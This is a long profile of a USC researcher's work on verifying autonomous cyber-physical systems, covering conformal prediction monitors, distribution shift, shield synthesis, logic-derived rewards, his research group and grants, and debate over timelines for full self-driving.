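An average can also hide differences between situations. At a junction, a car might safely turn left or right but break a rule by going straight on. A single range for its robustness would have to cover all three manoeuvres, so it would be of little use for any one of them. If going straight were rare, the monitor could also be wrong about it most of the time and still be right 95% of the time overall. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) generate many possible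 futures with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. They sort the futures by manoeuvre and calibrate each group separately, so the guarantee holds for every manoeuvre. In four case studies, including a junction with several vehicles, this gave much narrower ranges than a single calibration. However, each manoeuvre needs its own calibration runs, even if it is rare.

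Deshmukh has also applied conformal prediction to writing specifications. ConformalNL2LTL, by Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses language models to translate instructions in ordinary English into linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that describes the order of events. One model builds the formula by answering a series of questions. When conformal prediction shows that the model is too uncertain about an answer, it asks a second model and, if necessary, the user. The user chooses the proportion of translations that must be correct. The guarantee covers only the translation, so the formula will reproduce any flaws in the instruction.

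### When conditions change

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they assume the system will operate in the conditions that produced the calibration data. A departure from those conditions is called distribution shift. If engineers calibrate a monitor on dry roads and the car then drives in rain, forecasts may be worse, and far more than 5% of the errors may exceed the bound. Even a change in the mix of conditions can cause this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that standard conformal prediction falls short of its target if difficult cases become more common.

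One response is to assume a limit on the shift and enlarge the bound to allow for it. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) extended the predictive monitor this way. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) did the same for reachable sets, which are tubes that should contain a system's future path. They trained a network to imitate a simulator, calculated a tube that contains all the network's predictions, and widened it to cover the network's errors.

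In their experiments, they measure shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If the distance is at most 0.15, something that happens in 5% of simulated runs can happen in at most 20% of real ones. They therefore calibrate for about 95% in the simulator to guarantee 80% in the real world. The method's main weakness is that the permitted error rate must be larger than the shift. If the shift could be as large as 0.15, no amount of calibration data can give a 95% guarantee.

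Hashemi and colleagues created shifts by adding noise to simulated systems, a quadcopter drone and a two-variable oscillator. The last two columns show how often the network's errors stayed within the bound:

| System | Target | Assumed limit on shift | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 70% | 0.25 | 49.6% | 80.5% |
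| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The correction restored the guarantee each time. The quadcopter's tube contained every test run even without the correction, because other steps in the calculation had already made the tube too wide. The oscillator gives clearer evidence of a benefit, since its tube contained only 56.5% of runs without the correction and 95.9% with it. The researchers knew the limit held because they had designed the shifts and measured them with 300,000 simulated runs. Someone deploying a real drone would have to estimate the limit. Targets of 70% to 80% are also low for anything safety-critical.

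In *When Environments Shift* (2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues assume instead that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, changes with the shift. They train a diffusion model to generate the prediction errors typical of each value. While driving, the car measures the current value, generates 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors and calibrates on those. It adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors, then plans a path that avoids everywhere the other vehicles might go.

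The team tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, using those agents' average sideways speed as the observable quantity. They trained the diffusion model on five of the ten environments. When the car planned its whole path at the start, calibrating on one fixed set of data led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on synthetic data without the margin led to some. With the margin, the car met the 90% target and stayed safe almost every time in all ten environments. When the car replanned at every step, it avoided many collisions even with the versions whose predictions had failed, so better calibration helped less.

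Rahaman and colleagues consider the method fast enough for real-time use because each planning step takes less than half a second. But the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, so staying under half a second does not alone show that the planner can keep up. The guarantee holds only if the planner finds an acceptable path at every step, and estimating the margin requires some data from the new conditions or similar ones. The team has not yet dealt with shifts that the car causes, as when other drivers react to its manoeuvres, or with conditions that change more than once.

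Other researchers reweight the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes versions that give more weight to data resembling the new conditions, or to recent data if conditions drift gradually. The first version works only if the weights are right and the same inputs still lead to the same range of outcomes. All of these methods therefore replace the assumption of no shift with a weaker one about the shift, which someone still has to justify for a particular car or drone.

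### Correcting unsafe outputs

A monitor can only warn of a violation. Runtime assurance corrects or replaces an unsafe action before it takes effect. One method is a shield, a small program at the system's output that passes safe outputs through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones within the same time step. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for signals that are either true or false, and *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended it to numerical signals such as speed.

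An algorithm builds the shield by solving a game between two players. The first chooses the system's inputs and outputs, including any errors, and the second chooses the corrections. If the second player has a strategy that satisfies the requirement whatever the first does, that strategy becomes the shield.

Numbers complicate the game because some combinations of true and false statements about them are impossible. In the fuel controller from Toyota's benchmark, one requirement keeps the air-fuel error below 0.2 and another keeps it below 0.02. A shield that treats these as unrelated might choose an output that meets the second requirement but not the first, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues' algorithm removes such combinations while it builds the shield. When running, the shield first estimates a suitable number from the signal's recent values, which keeps the signal smooth. If the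 estimate breaks the requirement, a solver calculates a number that satisfies it.

The shield uses the safety requirement and the signals it refers to, but it needs no model of the system. It therefore works the same way whether the controller is a few lines of code or a large neural network. Wu and colleagues built 13 shields for applications including cruise control, drones and blood glucose control, and the algorithm took less than 1.2 seconds for each. The shields responded in under a microsecond when the output was safe and in under half a millisecond when it needed correction.

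In a driving simulation, a car approaching a junction had to stop while another approaching car was close. The researchers made the first car accelerate unexpectedly, which would have caused a collision, but the shield overrode the acceleration and the car stopped. On the fuel controller, the shield kept the reported air-fuel error within its limits throughout. This is a limited result because the shield corrected the signal that other components receive, not the mixture in the engine.

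Working without a model has other drawbacks. The shield guarantees that its output satisfies the formula, but not that a real car can brake hard enough to follow the command, so the engineer has to allow for stopping distance when writing the requirement. The shield also depends on its inputs, so it won't intervene if the detector misses the other car. The 2026 planner by Rahaman and colleagues handles the first problem by choosing only paths that its own car can follow, according to equations for the car's motion. It needs more knowledge in advance than a shield does, and its guarantee is probabilistic, whereas a shield's correction is certain to satisfy the formula.

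## Research group, awards, present roles and public statements

### The CPS-VIDA group

Deshmukh leads USC's CPS-VIDA research group, whose members wrote much of the USC work on learned systems. Its first doctoral graduate, Sara Mohammadinejad, finished in December 2022. She researched how to learn formulas from users' words and demonstrations. She also worked with USC's Chao Wang and Brandon Paulsen to extend differential verification to recurrent neural networks. This technique compares two similar networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, and proves a limit on how far their outputs can differ.

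Deshmukh credits three more doctoral students in *Logical Specifications meet Learning-based Control*, a talk at a workshop of the 2023 Conference on Decision and Control. Navid Hashemi led the research on reachable sets under distribution shift, Anand Balakrishnan led PerceMon, and Aniruddh Puranic led the work on teaching robots with demonstrations and STL. He also credits Lars Lindemann and Stefanos Nikolaidis at USC, Georgios Fainekos and Bardh Hoxha at Toyota, and Dejan Nickovic, a co-inventor of STL, at the Austrian Institute of Technology. Lindemann now holds an adjunct post at USC.

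Several of the group's grants came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). One ran from November 2019 to October 2023 and funded a project led by Paul Bogdan of USC. The aim was to find ways to control machines safely in uncertain surroundings and to make their learned parts easier to interpret. Bogdan and Deshmukh describe the project in *Uncertainty-aware Framework for Specifying, Designing and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*.

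A second NSF project, from January 2021 to December 2023, developed logics for camera-based detectors, the subject of PerceMon. Fainekos, then at Arizona State University, led the collaboration, and CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems, lists Deshmukh as lead investigator of USC's part. According to CPS-VO's *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, the project had a commercial purpose, because carmakers buy detectors from suppliers but the two sides had no formal language for stating what a detector must do.

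Other grants funded the group's work beyond cars. In 2021 NSF funded a project led by Mukund Raghothaman to design a query language for analysing computer networks, with advice from security experts. In 2022 Deshmukh and Jay Jung of Korea Aerospace University received a joint grant from USC's Airbus Institute for Engineering Research. Deshmukh also began a project with Siemens researchers in Princeton that year.

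### Awards and present posts

In February 2021 Deshmukh received an NSF CAREER award, which supports early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. His project aims to make deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as its policy, safer for mobile autonomous machines. USC's engineering school counted four junior faculty members who had won CAREER awards in the previous year (USC Viterbi, 2021).

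Deshmukh's biographies also list a 2021 Amazon Research Award but do not name the project. Purdue University's *Grama receives Amazon Research Award* (2021) describes the programme as providing unrestricted money and cloud-computing credits for academic and non-profit research. Amazon ran more than one round at about that time. One of the two calls in the spring 2021 round was for automated reasoning, the use of software to prove things by logic, according to Purdue University's *Samanta wins Amazon Research Award* (2021). That call fits Deshmukh's field, but he may have won in a different round.

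He was an assistant professor when he won both awards and had become an associate professor by 2024. USC's *Faculty Directory* still lists him at that rank. In May 2025 UC Riverside described him as a member of the Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science, part of USC's School of Advanced Computing. The directory's web address now contains the words "stevens", "computing" and "ai", which suggests that USC has since renamed the school.

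### The USC Center for Autonomy and AI

Deshmukh is also co-director of the USC Center for Autonomy and AI, which USC founded in August 2021. Its director is Rahul Jain, a professor of electrical and computer engineering. The centre is meant to bring researchers and companies together to work on problems that many industries share, from self-driving cars to energy systems.

*USC Launches New Center for Autonomy and AI* (Dawson, 2022) reports that companies pay for membership in the centre, and that the money supports faculty research and PhD fellowships. The founding industrial members were Siemens and Toyota, Deshmukh's former employer. By 2024 the centre was funding two major research projects a year and running a weekly seminar, according to *Coming To A Car, Robot And A Drone Near You* (Ballon, 2024).

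In return, companies get early access to research and potential recruits. Deshmukh told Ballon that the 2024 workshop had shown industry members the value of USC's doctoral students "as future interns and employees". Researchers also learn about problems that companies might not publish. At the 2023 workshop, representatives of Toyota and Siemens named "corner cases", rare situations that a system's designers did not prepare it for, as a bottleneck keeping more autonomous vehicles off the road.

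About 70 people attended the October 2025 workshop on whether foundation models could help. These general-purpose AI systems, which include the language models behind chatbots, are trained on very broad data. In USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Jain says that developers normally train a self-driving car only on driving data and a sidewalk robot only on sidewalk data, but that a single model trained on both might learn more and perhaps even work on warehouse robots.

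A panel with members from Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman agreed that ChatGPT-style language models were not yet adequate for autonomous vehicles and drones. Jain also reported scepticism that the language models of the time would be enough. Deshmukh was not on the panel, and the article does not quote him, so neither statement is evidence of his view.

At the workshop, Eren Aydemir of Ford Otosan, a Turkish vehicle maker developing self-driving trucks, explained that detectors tend to be overconfident in fog or poor light, a problem close to Deshmukh's research. Aydemir's team first tried rescaling the detector's confidence levels, which helped only a little. They then ran each image through the detector five times with small variations and treated disagreement between the results as a sign of uncertainty. Extra training on the uncertain images raised accuracy by 3%. The repeated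 runs identify images that are difficult for the detector, but unlike conformal prediction, they do not give a guaranteed probability of error.

### What logic and statistics can guarantee

Deshmukh states his position most clearly in the abstracts and slides of his talks, and it starts from the danger of learned systems. In the abstract that UC Riverside published, he describes autonomous systems as safety-critical because undesirable behaviour "can cause serious harm to human lives or property". Ballon mentions several fatal accidents involving cars with limited self-driving abilities. Deshmukh claims only that such harm is possible, which does not imply that these cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

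In an earlier talk, announced in Boston University's *CISE Seminar* (2022), Deshmukh attributes some of the danger to badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning. He proposes writing the requirement in logic and deriving the rewards from it.

If a robot that must collect a parcel and then deliver it is rewarded only on delivery, it may wander for a very long time without a reward, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and their Austrian colleagues represent the task as an automaton whose states record progress, such as "parcel collected". They give every situation a number for its distance from success and reward the robot for reducing that number. The robot is therefore rewarded for approaching the parcel and, once it has the parcel, for approaching the address.

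They proved that the best policy under these rewards also has the highest possible probability of completing the task, provided that success is final once the robot reaches it. Any requirement with a fixed deadline meets this condition. But the learning algorithm may not find the best policy, so Deshmukh writes in his slides that the result "needs verification". The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the highest possible probability is high. Even the best policy might succeed only 60% of the time.

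Logic also helps with corner cases, because a requirement can cover situations that nobody listed. "Never hit an obstacle" applies to a fallen tree even if no engineer thought of fallen trees, although the car must still recognise the tree as an obstacle. A car that stops in front of the tree forever also meets this requirement, so the engineer must add a requirement to make progress, and someone must decide how long a wait is acceptable. The open problems in Deshmukh's 2023 talk include whether existing logics can express enough and how to represent a perception system's uncertainty about its data.

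Deshmukh gave a keynote at VMCAI, a conference on verification, in January 2025. In the abstract, he argues that engineers can use statistical methods to verify a system controlled by a neural network without a formal model of its surroundings, with guarantees that are provable but probabilistic. He concedes that such methods "may lose out on the hard guarantees that formal tools offer".

In the keynote, Deshmukh applied the same approach to protocols that computers use to exchange messages. Proving a protocol safe usually requires an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the protocol can reach. He described learning invariants from recorded runs without verifying each candidate along the way, whereas the barrier-certificate method from Toyota used a solver to check every one.

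Jain set a stricter standard when discussing reinforcement learning for cars with Fan (2024) in *Unlocking the Road Ahead*. Jain accepted that simulations may tolerate occasional errors but said that "real-world deployment requires hard guarantees". A probabilistic guarantee does not seem to meet that standard. A 99.9% guarantee for each trip would still permit an average of 500 failures a week in a service with half a million weekly trips. A tighter guarantee requires more data. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration runs for a 99.9% guarantee, and at least 999,999 to limit failures to one in a million.

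Deshmukh's group has also worked on guarantees without probabilities. Computing STL robustness mostly means taking the smaller or larger of two numbers, and a neural network can do this with ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The smaller of *a* and *b*, for example, is

*a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. Hashemi, Deshmukh and colleagues used such neurons to turn a whole STL formula into a network. They connected it to the controller's network and to another network that imitates the physical system. The controller and system networks are repeated for each time step. The combined network takes a starting state and outputs the robustness of the resulting run. If an algorithm can prove that the output is positive for every permitted starting state, every run of the model satisfies the formula.

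The slides from 2023 compare two algorithms on three problems. The exact algorithm proved the requirement each time, in 260 to 1,903 seconds. The approximate one took 24 to 43 seconds but succeeded on only one of the three. The networks modeling the physical systems had just two or three hidden layers of ten neurons. Deshmukh notes that the method works less well as runs get longer and systems have more state variables.

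In his slides, he calls the imitation network the "elephant in the room". The proof is certain for that network, but it applies to a real drone only if the network imitates the drone accurately. Checking this requires data from the drone, so a hard guarantee of the kind Jain wants still depends partly on evidence from outside the proof. In his abstract for VMCAI, Deshmukh treats the two approaches as complementary and suggests that statistical results may be a starting point for more rigorous analysis.

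Deshmukh does not appear to have made any public statement about AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI.

### Full autonomy in five years

In April 2024 Fan wrote that Jain and Deshmukh were working to "reach full autonomous vehicles in five years", or by 2029, but the article does not quote either researcher giving that date. It opens with Fan's ride in Austin in a driverless car that stopped for a long time at a fallen tree trunk before slowly going round it. Deshmukh told Fan that perception was "the toughest challenge for engineers to break through". His lab was trying to improve how cars combine data from several sensors, so that they cope better with scenes unlike those in their training data.

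*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), first released as *Self-driving cars: Are we there yet?*, tests eight planners in the CARLA simulator. A planner is a program that decides where a car should go. The benchmark starts each score from the percentage of the route the car completes and lowers it for collisions and broken traffic rules. One planner finished every route in one group but committed so many infractions that it scored 28.5 out of 100.

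Some planners received exact information about surrounding traffic from the simulator, as if they had perfect perception. Others had to work from sensors. These are average scores for the best four:

| Planner | Information | All route groups | Longest routes | Avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact | 75.1 | 70.6 | 32.8 |
| CaRL | Exact | 74.4 | 67.9 | 35.5 |
| PDM-Lite | Exact | 72.0 | 64.0 | 35.9 |
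| TF++ | Camera and laser sensor | 53.6 | 2.5 | 33.7 |

The overall scores seem to support Deshmukh's view of perception, since the three planners with exact information scored about 20 points higher than TF++. Most of the gap comes from the longest routes, where small errors can accumulate and TF++ completed less than 5% of the distance. Without those routes, TF++ would average about 71, compared with 75 to 77 for the others.

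Perception does not seem to be the only bottleneck. In scenes with parked cars, accidents and construction, exact information gave planners almost no advantage, and no planner averaged more than 36. A car can know exactly where a construction barrier is and still fail to get round it safely. The planners also differ in design and training, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that better sensors alone would not have solved the problem Fan met in Austin.

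The paper concludes that self-driving cars are "still not there yet", based on tests of eight research planners in a simulator, not of commercial services. Robotaxis were already operating in a handful of American cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, when Ballon wrote in October 2024, but the article reports that experts thought it would be years before fully autonomous vehicles dominated the roads.

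Robotaxis carry passengers in particular cities, but not everywhere a person can drive, so whether they meet the five-year aim depends on what "full" means.
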